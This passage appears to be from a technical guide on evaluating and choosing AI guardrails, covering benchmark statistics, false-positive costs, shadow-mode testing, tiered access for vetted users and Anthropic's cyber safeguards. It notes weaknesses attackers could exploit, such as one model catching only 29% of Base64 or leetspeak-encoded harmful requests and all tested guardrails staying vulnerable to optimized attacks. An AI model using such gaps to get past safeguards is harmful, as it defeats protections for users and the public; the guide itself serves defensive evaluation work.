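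Whether a cascade is worth running also depends on traffic. The cascade in the example saves about $850 in running costs per million requests. At a million requests a day, that could easily pay for the work of maintaining a second guardrail, but at 10,000 requests a day it saves only about $8.50 a day.

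## Why test scores differ from results on live traffic

Every expected cost in the earlier examples depends on a detection rate and a false-positive rate from a test set. If a guardrail flags 1% of a company's harmless requests when the test showed 0.1%, the company will have ten times as many false blocks as it planned for. An error that large can come from too few test items, the choice of items, or changes after the test.

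### Too few harmless examples

Qwen3Guard-8B flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in *BELLS-O*, but Waibl and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0% to 1.3% for its false-positive rate. At 1.3%, it would block about 13,000 of every million harmless requests. If each false block costs $1, those blocks would cost $13,000, about 100 times the $129 cost of a million checks.

If a guardrail's true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that it flags none of *n* harmless items is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *f*, the company needs enough items to make that chance 5% or less:

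$$(1-f)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

The company needs about 6,000 harmless examples with none flagged to get a limit of 0.05%. With 300 examples, the formula gives a limit of 1.0%. The published 1.3% is higher mostly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Many good guardrails would fail this test. One with a true rate of 0.02%, well below the limit, would flag at least one of 6,000 examples about 70% of the time. Allowing one flag requires about 9,500 examples, and allowing two requires about 12,600.

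Running the same examples again doesn't reduce the uncertainty in test scores. Waibl and colleagues repeated nearly all their content-moderation tests five times and got almost the same results each time, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of prompts.

Many versions of one request add little information either. BET's 8,233 harmful prompts come from only ten requests. GPT-5.2 caught 94.8% of them, and if the prompts were independent, the 95% interval would extend about half a percentage point either way. Waibl and colleagues allow for the shared requests and give an interval of 90.1% to 99.6%, roughly as wide as fewer than 100 independent prompts would produce. All 836 of BET's harmless prompts contain the same sentence, which could explain why the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged about half of them, compared with 12% of the harmless prompts in the in-house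 jailbreak set.

### The choice of harmless examples

Llorente-Saguer tested guardrails on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and on harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous. At a 1% false-positive rate on the Alpaca instructions, the 9B version of ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source. At a 1% false-positive rate on XSTest, it caught only 15% to 31%.

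XSTest includes harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. ShieldGemma scores many of these as high as harmful prompts. Keeping false alarms at 1% therefore requires a much higher threshold, and most of the harmful prompts fall below it. A company that kept the lower threshold would catch more harmful requests but also block many harmless questions like these.

Not every guardrail has this problem. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% of harmful prompts with either kind of harmless example. Llorente-Saguer's own probe did better with XSTest, detecting 77% of prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 60% with ordinary instructions. These figures are rough because XSTest has only 250 prompts, so two or three of them determine the 1% threshold.

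The choice of examples can reverse the ranking of two models. On the in-house jailbreak set in *BELLS-O*, GPT-5.2 flags 7.8% of harmless prompts and Ministral 3B flags 40.7%. On WildJailbreak, GPT-5.2 flags 32.4% and Ministral 3B flags 11.9%. A vendor could publish an accurate number from whichever dataset makes its model look better.

A company can predict a guardrail's false-positive rate on its own traffic by dividing its harmless requests into groups, measuring the rate in each, and weighting each rate by the group's share of those requests. Suppose a guardrail flags 20% of harmless requests that sound dangerous and 0.1% of other harmless requests. The overall rate would be about 0.3% for a shop where 1% of harmless requests sound dangerous, and about 10% for a security company where half do.

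### What counts as harmful

Qwen3Guard's score can change a lot depending on whether its "controversial" label counts as harmful, even when its answers are the same. Strict mode counts the label as harmful, and loose mode counts it as safe. On *BELLS-O*, Qwen3Guard-8B catches 94.9% of harmful requests in strict mode and 82.3% in loose mode. For harmful outputs, the rates are 95.8% and 88.8%. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, loose mode would miss 126 more of them per million requests than strict mode.

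The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial content as text whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy. To label training examples, the developers trained a stricter model and a looser one, and marked an example as controversial when the two disagreed. The label may therefore not match what a particular company considers borderline.

*BELLS-O* may understate the disadvantage of strict mode because it leaves out borderline requests, which that mode is most likely to flag by mistake. Qwen3Guard-8B flags none of the benchmark's harmless items, even in strict mode. Waibl and colleagues expect borderline requests to raise false-positive rates, but did not measure the effect.

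Whether strict mode is worthwhile depends on the cost of a false block. At $20 per miss, its 126 extra catches are worth $2,520 per million requests. If a false block costs $0.05, strict mode is worthwhile as long as it flags less than an additional 5% of harmless requests. At $1.77 per false block, as in the earlier shop example, that limit falls to 0.14%. A test with 300 harmless items is too small to show whether the true rate is below 0.14%.

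The better mode also varies by benchmark. The table shows F1 scores for Qwen3Guard-8B on English prompts, with each mode's average calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
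| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 90.0, which uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. A company would get that result only if it always knew which mode suited the labels. With either mode fixed, the average is slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.0. Qwen3Guard scored higher in loose mode on ToxicChat, which consists of prompts that people sent to a real chatbot, so a consumer company has reason to test both modes.

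A company's rules may also cover subjects that a guardrail's training did not. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark separate from the PolyGuard guardrails, tested 19 guardrails against rules taken from more than 150 policy documents. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of violations of cybersecurity rules but only 3.4% of violations of rules based on the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Its 70.4% detection rate on *BELLS-O* inputs would be a poor guide for a company enforcing privacy rules.

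Jailbreak wrappers cause a similar disagreement. *BELLS-O* labels a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless, while the Qwen Team's policy has a separate category for attempts to override a model's instructions. On the in-house jailbreak set, Lakera Guard catches 85.7% of harmful prompts and GPT-5.2 catches 84.4%, but Lakera Guard also flags 53.6% of the harmless ones, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.2. If a company wanted to flag every prompt in the set, Lakera Guard would look like the better system instead of GPT-5.2, with a detection rate of about 81% compared with about 74%, even though neither system's answers had changed. Actual relabeling would need more care, because some of the harmless prompts are only lists of innocent questions.

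### Clues in the test items

Waibl and colleagues became suspicious when Ministral 3B caught about 97% of harmful requests in their first run, far more than any other system. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of those requests. The researchers had another model rewrite them, and Ministral 3B's detection rate fell to about 94%. The other guardrails' scores changed little, so the rewriting probably hadn't made the requests harder to detect in general.

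Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests were rewritten, so a fall of three points overall, or about 33 fewer requests caught, is a fall of roughly nine points on the rewritten ones. Waibl and colleagues think Ministral 3B was detecting traces of its own model family's writing style. Real users don't write in that style, so the extra detection would not carry over to live traffic.

The researchers later found no sign that Mistral models still had a special advantage, but they found that Claude models had a larger one. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 77.4% of the model-written requests and 57.8% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 81.9% and 69.7%. Haiku had helped select the model-written requests, and the researchers can't rule out that it favored requests that Claude models easily recognize. A company that uses one model to write or select its test items should compare results on those items with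 results on items that people wrote.

The clue can be as simple as final punctuation. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every harmful prompt from AdvBench, a public dataset, ended with a punctuation mark, while only 0.1% of the ordinary Alpaca instructions did. Checking only the last character separated the two sets almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before running any tests, since otherwise a classifier could have scored very well just by detecting it.

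Test items can also leak into training data. A guardrail trained on the exact prompts may catch them but miss similar new ones. This risk is greatest for public datasets, and the results in *BELLS-O* show the pattern that leakage would produce. All 24 systems in the input test caught a larger share of the prompts from public datasets than of those the researchers wrote, with a median gap of about 11 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 caught 80.6% of the public prompts and 52.0% of the new ones.

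The public prompts may have been more blatant, so the gap doesn't prove leakage. The mix of harm categories can't explain much of the gap, because it is nearly the same in both groups. Whatever the cause, a company that tests Llama Guard 4 only on public prompts could get a much higher score than it would on prompts its staff wrote for the test.

### Instructions and software settings

Changing a general model's prompt can also change which model is most accurate. The table shows the accuracy of all four models in the earlier prompt comparison. The third prompt adds the 11 harm categories to the policy-style prompt.

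| Model | One line | Policy | Policy with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

With a one-line prompt, gpt-oss-120b ranks first and GPT-5.2 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 19 points. With the policy prompt, Mistral Large 3 ranks first and GPT-5.2 leads Claude by less than two points. The main results use the one-line prompt for every general model, so they understate how well Claude can do with better instructions.

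A company that writes its own prompt should choose the prompt using one set of examples and measure its error rates on another. If the company tries ten prompts and reports the highest score, that score is partly due to luck.

Software settings can matter as much as the prompt. ThinkGuard's detection rate on inputs was 9.0 points higher than in a run about six months earlier, while ShieldGemma-2B's was 6.5 points lower. The researchers ran both models themselves, so no outside provider could have changed the models without the researchers knowing. A company that uses a model from a benchmark without also copying the benchmark's input format, output limit and method for reading answers may get a different detection rate.

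### Changes in languages and text length

The prompts in *BELLS-O* are almost all in English, and the content-moderation requests are mostly short. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guardrail, gives scores by language for several systems. Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode scores 89.4 out of 100 in English, 90.6 in Korean and 82.7 in Chinese. The Chinese score is the lowest among the ten languages listed separately, even though Qwen3Guard's training data contained more Chinese than any other language. Llama Guard 3 scores 80.0 in Arabic and 66.9 in English.

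A company can't assume that a model scores best in English or that more training data guarantees a higher score. Unless the prompts are equivalent in every language, differences in scores between languages come partly from the prompts. A company entering a new market needs examples from people who speak the language, since translated test prompts may leave out local slang and subjects.

Prompt length can make a larger difference. In Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini, the simple probe missed about 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts. If a chatbot starts accepting uploaded documents, its old test results may be a poor guide to how the same guardrail performs on the new traffic. The company should also check whether its software cuts off long texts before the guardrail reads them.

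### Changes in models and attackers

Replacing a guardrail with a newer version can improve some results and make others much worse. The table shows the detection rates Kang and colleagues found for three versions of Llama Guard.

| Rules | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media messages | 36.3% | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 86.2% | 69.8% | 75.9% |
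| Finance | 82.8% | 49.0% | 60.6% |
| GDPR | 60.2% | 24.5% | 3.4% |

A messaging service would benefit from both upgrades, at least in detection, but a company that relied on Llama Guard 2 to enforce privacy rules would lose nearly all its protection by moving to Llama Guard 4. Companies therefore need to test each upgrade on their own categories.

A company that uses an outside provider may not be able to choose when to switch models. By the time Waibl and colleagues repeated their tests, xAI had withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast from its API.

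Attackers also change their methods. Suppose a guardrail catches 99% of attempts with each of nine attack methods and 10% with a tenth. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of about 90%. If attackers learn to use only the tenth, the rate falls to 10%. Kang and colleagues found that all 19 guardrails remained vulnerable to attacks that software had optimized against guardrails. A score on a fixed set of attacks will usually overstate protection against people who can see whether an attack worked and try again.

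### Replaying logs and running in shadow mode

A company can remove many of these differences by testing guardrails on its own traffic. The cheapest way is to replay logged requests in large batches. The company can run every shortlisted guardrail on the same requests and compare the outputs.

Logs of live traffic have gaps, however. If an earlier guardrail blocked a request before the model answered, the log contains no answer for an output guardrail to check. People may also have stopped sending requests they expected to be blocked. Replaying logged requests in batches also doesn't usefully measure the delay on live traffic.

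In *shadow mode*, the guardrail runs on live traffic and the company records its verdicts without acting on them. This test measures delay during busy hours and covers current users, languages and documents.

Shadow mode makes the false-positive rate fairly easy to measure. In the first section's example, the guardrail flags 10,940 of a million requests, and 950 of those are harmful. If the company labels a random sample of 500 flags, it will find that about 8.7% are harmful, give or take 2.5 points. Nearly all the flags are false alarms, so that uncertainty hardly affects the false-positive rate, which must be between about 0.97% and 1.03%. At $2 per review, reviewing the sample costs $1,000.

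The number of flags alone isn't enough to compare a test with live use, because it combines correct flags with mistaken ones. Anthropic's published refusal rates for live traffic have the same limitation. A company also needs to use the same guardrail, threshold and definition of harm in both settings.

Shadow mode also can't show how people react to being blocked. Customers don't leave over a verdict they never see, and attackers have no reason to look for a way around a guardrail that isn't stopping them.

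### Finding the misses

Missed harmful requests are much harder to count because they are scattered among far more harmless ones. In the same example, only 50 of the 989,060 unflagged requests are harmful, or about one in 19,800. If *u* is the share of unflagged requests that are harmful, a company has to label about 3/*u* unflagged requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

The table shows the number of labels needed at a base rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The cost assumes ten seconds per label and a wage of $60 an hour.

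| Detection rate | Misses per million requests | Unflagged requests per miss | Labels needed to find one | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 4,900 | 15,000 | $2,500 |
| 95% | 50 | 19,800 | 59,000 | $9,900 |
| 99% | 10 | 98,900 | 296,000 | $49,000 |

One miss is too few to estimate a detection rate. The company would have to label about 198,000 unflagged requests to expect ten misses from the guardrail with a 95% detection rate, and even then the estimate could easily be off by half.

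Labeling errors make this harder. If labelers wrongly mark one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, 59,000 labels will produce about 59 false misses along with three real ones. A second person should check every apparent miss.

A company can find misses faster by labeling the unflagged requests that are most likely to be harmful. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 2% of unflagged requests with the highest scores. About one request in 500 in that group is harmful, so labeling 1,500 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. If the guardrail doesn't produce scores, the company can run a second guardrail on the unflagged requests and label the ones it flags. If the second guardrail catches 90% of harmful requests, flags 1% of harmless ones and makes independent errors, about one in 220 of the requests it flags will be a miss. This method won't find harmful requests that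 both guardrails miss.

The company still has to sample the low-scoring requests if it wants to estimate the total. If group *h* contains *N* requests and the company labels *n* of them and finds *m* misses, the estimated total is

$$\sum_h N_h\,\frac{m_h}{n_h}$$

Suppose it labels 5,000 requests from the high-scoring group and 5,000 from the rest. It will probably find about ten misses in the first group and none in the second. The first group contains about 19,800 requests, so the estimate is 19,800 × 10/5,000, or about 40 misses, which is correct. The estimate for the second group is zero, although it contains ten misses. Finding none in 5,000 is compatible even with about 580 misses among the 969,000 low-scoring requests. Targeted sampling is a good way to discover what a guardrail misses, but it can't prove that the total is small.

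### Gradual release and appeals

After shadow mode, a company can let the guardrail block requests for a small random group of users. Suppose a service has a million requests a day and starts with 1% of its users. That group sends roughly 420 requests an hour, and the guardrail should flag about five of them. If a faulty setting makes it flag 10% instead, the company will see about 42 flags and can turn the guardrail off before most users notice.

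Assigning whole accounts to each group works better than assigning individual requests. Otherwise, a customer whose request is blocked could send it again and succeed, which would hide how people react to being blocked and give attackers extra attempts.

A group that small can reveal a large fault but not a small rise in cancellations. A 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false blocks a day in the group. If one in 100 blocked customers leaves, the company loses one extra customer a day, a change that ordinary cancellations could easily hide. To estimate the effect, the company needs to test a larger group for several weeks and compare it with a group that still has no blocking.

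Appeals can reveal false blocks that the company didn't think to test for, such as a medical term that the guardrail treats as sexual content. But they measure the false-positive rate poorly, because most people won't appeal and some people with harmful requests will. If 1% of wrongly blocked users appealed, the 9,990 false blocks in the earlier example would produce only about 100 appeals. A random sample of flags gives a better estimate of the rate. Appeals also never reveal the harmful requests that got through.

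### Finding out what has changed

After release, most companies can easily track the daily number of flags, but they can't tell from that number alone why it changed. In the example with 10,940 flags per million requests, if the base rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the number of flags rises to 11,880. If the false-positive rate instead rises from 1% to 1.1%, the number rises to 11,939. These totals are almost the same, although the first change means twice as many attacks and the second means about 1,000 more blocked customers.

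Labeling a few hundred new flags can distinguish between the two explanations, because about 16% of flags would be harmful under the first and about 8% under the second.

The company can also keep a fixed set of labeled texts and run it through the guardrail every week. If the answers change, the model or its software has changed. If they stay the same while the number of flags on live traffic rises, the traffic has probably changed, and the company needs to label some of that traffic before it moves the threshold. It should keep the fixed set out of the guardrail's training data and add new cases to a separate set, so that weekly results stay comparable.

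## Choosing and recommending a guardrail for given conditions

Once a company has test results, rough prices and a plan for checking its own traffic, it can choose a guardrail in seven steps:

1. Define what counts as harmful and what the software will do after a flag.
2. Remove every option that breaks a hard limit, such as a maximum delay.
3. Remove every option that another one beats on at least one measure and matches or beats on the rest.
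4. Calculate the expected cost of the options that remain.
5. Repeat the calculation over a plausible range for each uncertain input.
6. Test the winner on the company's own traffic, starting in shadow mode.
7. Write down what would reopen the choice.

Choosing a guardrail starts with defining harm, because the definition determines which test results are relevant. In the input test by Waibl and colleagues, OpenAI's free moderation service catches 74% of harmful requests overall but only 38% of those involving scams, fraud and other manipulation. Llama Guard 4 catches 70% overall and 42% of hate speech. A payment company would care most about the fraud figure, and a social network about the hate speech figure.

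The response to a flag also has to come early, because it largely determines the price of a false block.

A hard limit is one the company wouldn't relax for any saving. It might be a legal duty, a maximum risk for the most serious harms, or the longest delay the product can have and still be usable. Valdes Gonzalez adds requirements that guardrail benchmarks rarely measure, such as being able to lock a model's version, reproduce an old decision and return to an earlier version. A bank that has to explain a decision a year later may need to rule out any model its provider can change without notice.

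If the company would accept a slower guardrail in return for enough extra detection, delay isn't a hard limit. The company should assign delay a weight and consider it in the fourth step.

### Jailbreaks with a 15% cap on false positives

Suppose a company wants to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while flagging at most 15% of harmless requests. That limit would be very loose for ordinary traffic, but the harmless requests in this test are written inside jailbreak wrappers.

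Ten of the 19 systems in the jailbreak test by Waibl and colleagues exceed the cap. One of them is GPT-5.2, which has the highest detection rate of any general model but a false-positive rate of 15.9%. Of the nine remaining systems, Grok 4.1 Fast beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all four measures, so the company can drop Sonnet, the only system the third step removes.

The table shows which remaining system has the highest detection rate as the company adds limits on average delay and running cost.

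| Further limits | Leader | Detection (95% interval) | False positives | Delay | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% (86.4–90.0%) | 14.7% | 2.46 s | $0.136 |
| 2 seconds | GPT-5.4 | 86.4% (84.2–88.5%) | 12.5% | 0.94 s | $0.941 |
| 2 seconds and $0.20 per 1,000 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.6% (83.2–86.0%) | 14.1% | 0.66 s | $0.097 |

Each new limit lowers the best available detection rate by 1.8 points, but neither drop is clearly real. If the errors are independent, the published intervals imply that gpt-oss-120b's lead over GPT-5.4 could be anywhere from −1.0 to 4.6 points, and GPT-5.4's lead over Grok anywhere from −0.8 to 4.4. Only the 3.6-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and Grok has a range that excludes zero (1.3 to 5.9).

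A paired test would be more precise, but GPT-5.4 and Grok aren't among the five systems that Waibl and colleagues compared that way on jailbreaks. The company could run the test itself on the published prompts.

The delay figures are also worth rechecking before ruling out a guardrail for exceeding the limit. The 2.46 seconds for gpt-oss-120b is an average through one hosting company, Together AI. The model's weights are public, so a faster host might bring the delay under two seconds.

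### How much depends on the cap

The false-positive rates are no more certain than the detection rates. The 95% interval is 12.5% to 16.9% for gpt-oss-120b, 12.2% to 16.0% for Grok and 13.6% to 18.2% for GPT-5.2. All three include 15%, so the test can't show which of these systems really meet the cap. Small changes to the cap change the winner:

| Cap on false positives | No other limit | 2 seconds | 2 seconds and $0.20 |
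|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5-mini |
| 15% | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| 16% | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| 18% | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano |

If the 15% cap is a hard limit, the company can require the whole interval to lie below it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini both meet this stricter requirement, with upper ends of 14.7% and 9.4%. GPT-5.4 would then rank first with or without the delay limit, and GPT-5-mini would rank first once the company added the cost limit. If the company chose 15% only because it was a round number, it would do better to replace the cap with a penalty for each false block.

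The averages also hide large differences between the three sets of harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, GPT-5.4 flags 31.0%, gpt-oss-120b flags 25.2% and Grok flags 13.8%. On the in-house set, they flag 4.4%, 7.4% and 11.5% respectively. If the company's harmless traffic resembles WildJailbreak, only Grok meets the cap. If it resembles the in-house set, all three meet it, but Grok flags the most harmless prompts.

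### Choosing by expected cost

Picking the guardrail with the highest detection rate within the limits treats every false-positive rate below the cap as equally good. We can account for the differences using the assumptions from the earlier worked example: one request in a thousand is harmful, a false block costs $0.05, and delay within the two-second limit costs nothing.

| Limits besides the 15% cap | Highest detection | Cheapest if a miss costs $20 | Price of a miss above which the detection leader is cheapest |
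|---|---|---|---|
| None | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5-mini | $53 |
| 2 seconds | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5-mini | $67 |
| 2 seconds and $0.20 | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5-mini | $104 |

GPT-5-mini catches only 81.5% of jailbreaks, but it flags 7.6% of harmless requests, about half the rate of gpt-oss-120b or Grok. If each missed jailbreak costs $20, its total cost is about $7,600 per million requests, compared with $9,800 for gpt-oss-120b, $9,900 for GPT-5.4 and $10,200 for Grok.

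The cap on running cost is a bad idea at these prices. GPT-5.4 costs $844 more than Grok to run on a million requests, but it wrongly blocks about 16,000 fewer harmless ones, which is worth about $799. It also misses 18 fewer attacks, so choosing Grok to save on running cost loses money overall if each missed attack costs more than about $2.50.

The fifth step is to vary the inputs, including the mix of attacks. GPT-5-mini has a serious weakness that its average doesn't show. It catches 29% of harmful requests written in Base64, leetspeak and similar encodings, while GPT-5.4 catches 91.5%. If attackers noticed this and encoded all their requests, GPT-5.4 would become cheaper once a miss cost more than about $5. A company choosing GPT-5-mini could avoid much of this problem by decoding such text before the check or rejecting it.

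The best guardrail also has to be available, and xAI has already withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast from its API. A company should record the second-best option so that it doesn't have to start again when a provider retires a model.

### A busy service that checks every request

The same steps lead to a very different choice for a service that moderates 10 million plainly worded requests a day, can add no more than a quarter of a second to each, and accepts a false-positive rate of up to 1%.

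Nine guardrails in the input test meet both limits, and all nine are specialized. The fastest general model, Ministral 3B, takes 0.43 seconds. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode has the highest detection rate, at 94.9%.

The main cheaper alternative to the 8B model is Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which catches 92.7% of harmful requests. In large batches, checking 10 million requests costs about $43 with the 8B model and $8 with the 0.6B model. If 0.1% of the requests are harmful, the 8B model catches about 220 more of them for an extra $35, or 16 cents each, which almost any company would pay.

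When the guardrails check requests one at a time, both cost about $1,290 a day, so the smaller model is no longer cheaper. This service receives about 116 requests a second, so its actual costs would fall between the two cases.

The smaller model also catches fewer requests about self-harm, 80% compared with 91% for the 8B model. The category has 100 prompts, so the exact size of this gap is uncertain, but it gives the company another reason to pay the $35.

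False positives matter far more than either model's price. If the service wrongly blocked 1% of its harmless requests, it would block about 100,000 a day, which would cost $5,000 at $0.05 each. The benchmark has only 300 harmless requests, too few to confirm that any of the nine meets the limit, so the company should spend its testing budget on a large sample of its own.

### An agent that reads untrusted text

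An agent that reads web pages needs a guardrail that detects injected instructions. Suppose its developer sets the same limits of a quarter of a second and a 1% false-positive rate, because the agent may read dozens of texts in one job.

Four detectors meet these limits in the prompt-injection test: PIGuard, LLM Guard and two versions of Prompt Guard 2. PIGuard catches the most injections, at 92.1% (interval 89.8% to 94.3%), followed by LLM Guard at 62.9% (59.0% to 66.7%). Their published intervals don't overlap, so PIGuard is the clear winner on this test. There was no such clear winner in the published intervals for jailbreaks.

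PIGuard flags 58.5% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, so it would have failed the earlier 15% cap. A company that rejected it as a jailbreak detector should still consider it for an agent.

However, the gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because no test in *BELLS-O* involves an agent. PIGuard's 0.3% false-positive rate comes from two collections of single prompts. Agents also read a lot of JSON, XML and Markdown, the formats in which PIGuard flagged every harmless request in the jailbreak test. The developer can run PIGuard on a few thousand results from the agent's own tools to find out whether ordinary data triggers false positives.

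Long pages could also push PIGuard past the delay limit. Splitting a page into pieces and checking them in parallel would be faster, but each additional piece adds another chance of a false alarm. The developer should then measure attack success and task completion for the whole agent.

### A weak recommendation and a better one

Whoever makes the choice usually has to explain it to someone else, who may not know which assumptions it depends on. Suppose an English-language service for interactive fiction needs a jailbreak detector. A weak recommendation might read:

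> Use gpt-oss-120b. It has the best jailbreak detection of any guardrail with an acceptable false-positive rate.

The statement is accurate if "acceptable" means 15%, but it leaves out the 2.46-second delay and gives no way to tell whether the advice suits this company. A better recommendation would be:

We recommend using the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5-mini to check each request before the story model answers it, and having a more cautious model answer any request it flags. We also recommend rejecting text in Base64 and similar encodings before the check, because GPT-5-mini catches only 29% of harmful requests in that form. We assume a million requests a day, most of them role-play, of which 0.1% are harmful. We also assume that a miss costs $20 and a false block $0.05, and that the average delay must stay below two seconds and the false-positive rate below 15%. In *BELLS-O*, GPT-5-mini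 caught 81.5% of jailbreaks (95% interval 80.1% to 83.0%) and flagged 7.6% of harmless requests (5.8% to 9.4%). It took 0.95 seconds per check and cost $0.105 per 1,000 checks. Its expected cost is about $7,600 per million requests, compared with $9,600 for Mistral Large 3, the next cheapest option within the limits, and $20,000 for no guardrail. If the other assumptions hold, GPT-5-mini stays cheapest as long as a miss costs between $5 and $67, between 0.025% and 0.33% of requests are harmful, or a false block costs no more than $0.18. Its false-positive rate is the least certain input, because it ranged from 1% to 18% across three test sets. The tests did not cover attacks spread over several messages. We recommend running GPT-5-mini in shadow mode for two weeks before launch and choosing again if it breaks either limit on live traffic. This recommendation expires after six months, or sooner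 if OpenAI withdraws the model or changes its price, or if samples of live traffic put any assumption outside the ranges above.

This version recommends a model with a lower detection rate than gpt-oss-120b, which would look like a mistake without the prices. It gives ranges, so a reader who thinks a miss costs $100 can see that the advice doesn't apply. The company can also set alerts based on the ranges. If monthly sampling puts the share of harmful requests at 0.5%, the company should repeat the calculation, and GPT-5.4 will probably be the better choice.

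The six-month expiry is a judgment call. Valdes Gonzalez points out that the behavior, price and response time of a model behind an API can change without any action by the company using it. A company that runs an open model on its own processors can keep the model fixed, so it might review less often, but its users and attackers will still change.

### Different safeguards for different users

We have assumed so far that every user faces the same guardrail. A company can often do better by setting different guardrails for different groups of users, especially in fields such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, but the company plans to give vetted users looser limits.

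Vetting users changes the base rate of harmful requests by keeping out some people with bad intentions and by affecting how the company should label certain requests. For example, a request for a working exploit may be harmful from an anonymous user but legitimate from someone with permission to test the target system.

Vetting also changes how much harm both errors do. A false block does more harm when it keeps a professional from getting an answer they need for work. Vetting could raise or lower the expected harm from a miss. The company knows who a vetted user is and can cut off or report them, which makes harm less likely. But a criminal who steals a vetted account gets more help from the model than an ordinary user would.

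Suppose a company receives 100,000 security questions from the public and another 100,000 from vetted users. Its guardrail has a strict setting that catches 98% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones, and a loose setting that catches 80% and flags 0.2%. Both settings have the same delay and running cost.

| | Public | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 10 |
| Price of a miss | $500 | $500 |
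| Price of a false block | $0.50 | $10 |
| Total cost, strict setting | $12,475 | $50,095 |
| Total cost, loose setting | $100,099 | $3,000 |

The strict setting is much cheaper when applied to the public, and the loose one is much cheaper when applied to vetted users. If the company had to use one setting for everyone, the strict one would be best, at a total cost of $62,570. Using the better setting for each group costs $15,475, so vetting is worthwhile only if it costs less than the difference of about $47,000.

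A guardrail is still worthwhile for the vetted group, since letting every request through would cost $5,000. The loose setting stops being the better choice for them if a miss costs more than about $27,000, or if more than about 0.5% of their requests are harmful. Vetting therefore has to continue after the first identity check, for example by watching for accounts that suddenly change how they use the model.

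Separating the groups raises the share of harmful requests from 0.5% overall to 1% in the public group, because many harmless questions move to the vetted group. This justifies a stricter threshold for everyone still in the public group, including defenders who can't get vetted. A false block still costs those defenders $10, so a company that uses the public price of $0.50 will underestimate the harm to them.

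### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, as two configurations with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organizations get direct access. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that access to Mythos 5.1 was limited at release to certain US organizations, so a hospital or security team elsewhere would have had to use Fable 5.1.

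The cyber safeguards are modeled on Constitutional Classifiers. A probe sends anything related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests.

This response to a flag makes a false block less disruptive and supports Anthropic's main safety argument. In the company's tests of cyber capability, the classifiers fired consistently, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that releasing Fable 5.1 gives the public no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 did. That conclusion depends on attackers failing to get past the classifiers.

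Anthropic accepts more false blocks on the new model than on Claude Opus 5 because the new model is better at cyberattacks. It chose a "wider safety margin" while it works on the classifiers' accuracy. A missed attack is expected to do more harm when the model is more capable, which justifies a lower threshold for blocking. Anthropic explains this qualitatively and doesn't publish a figure for the harm from a missed attack or a false block.

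Fable 5.1's safeguards also use the type of request as a clue to who is asking. The model will search source code for vulnerabilities, but the safeguards block searches of compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule also blocks the defenders who work with compiled programs.

### How Anthropic revised its choice

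Anthropic had set its safeguards more strictly three months earlier. Its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, said the company had tuned them conservatively to release the model both safely and quickly. The safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) caused a switch to Opus 4.8.

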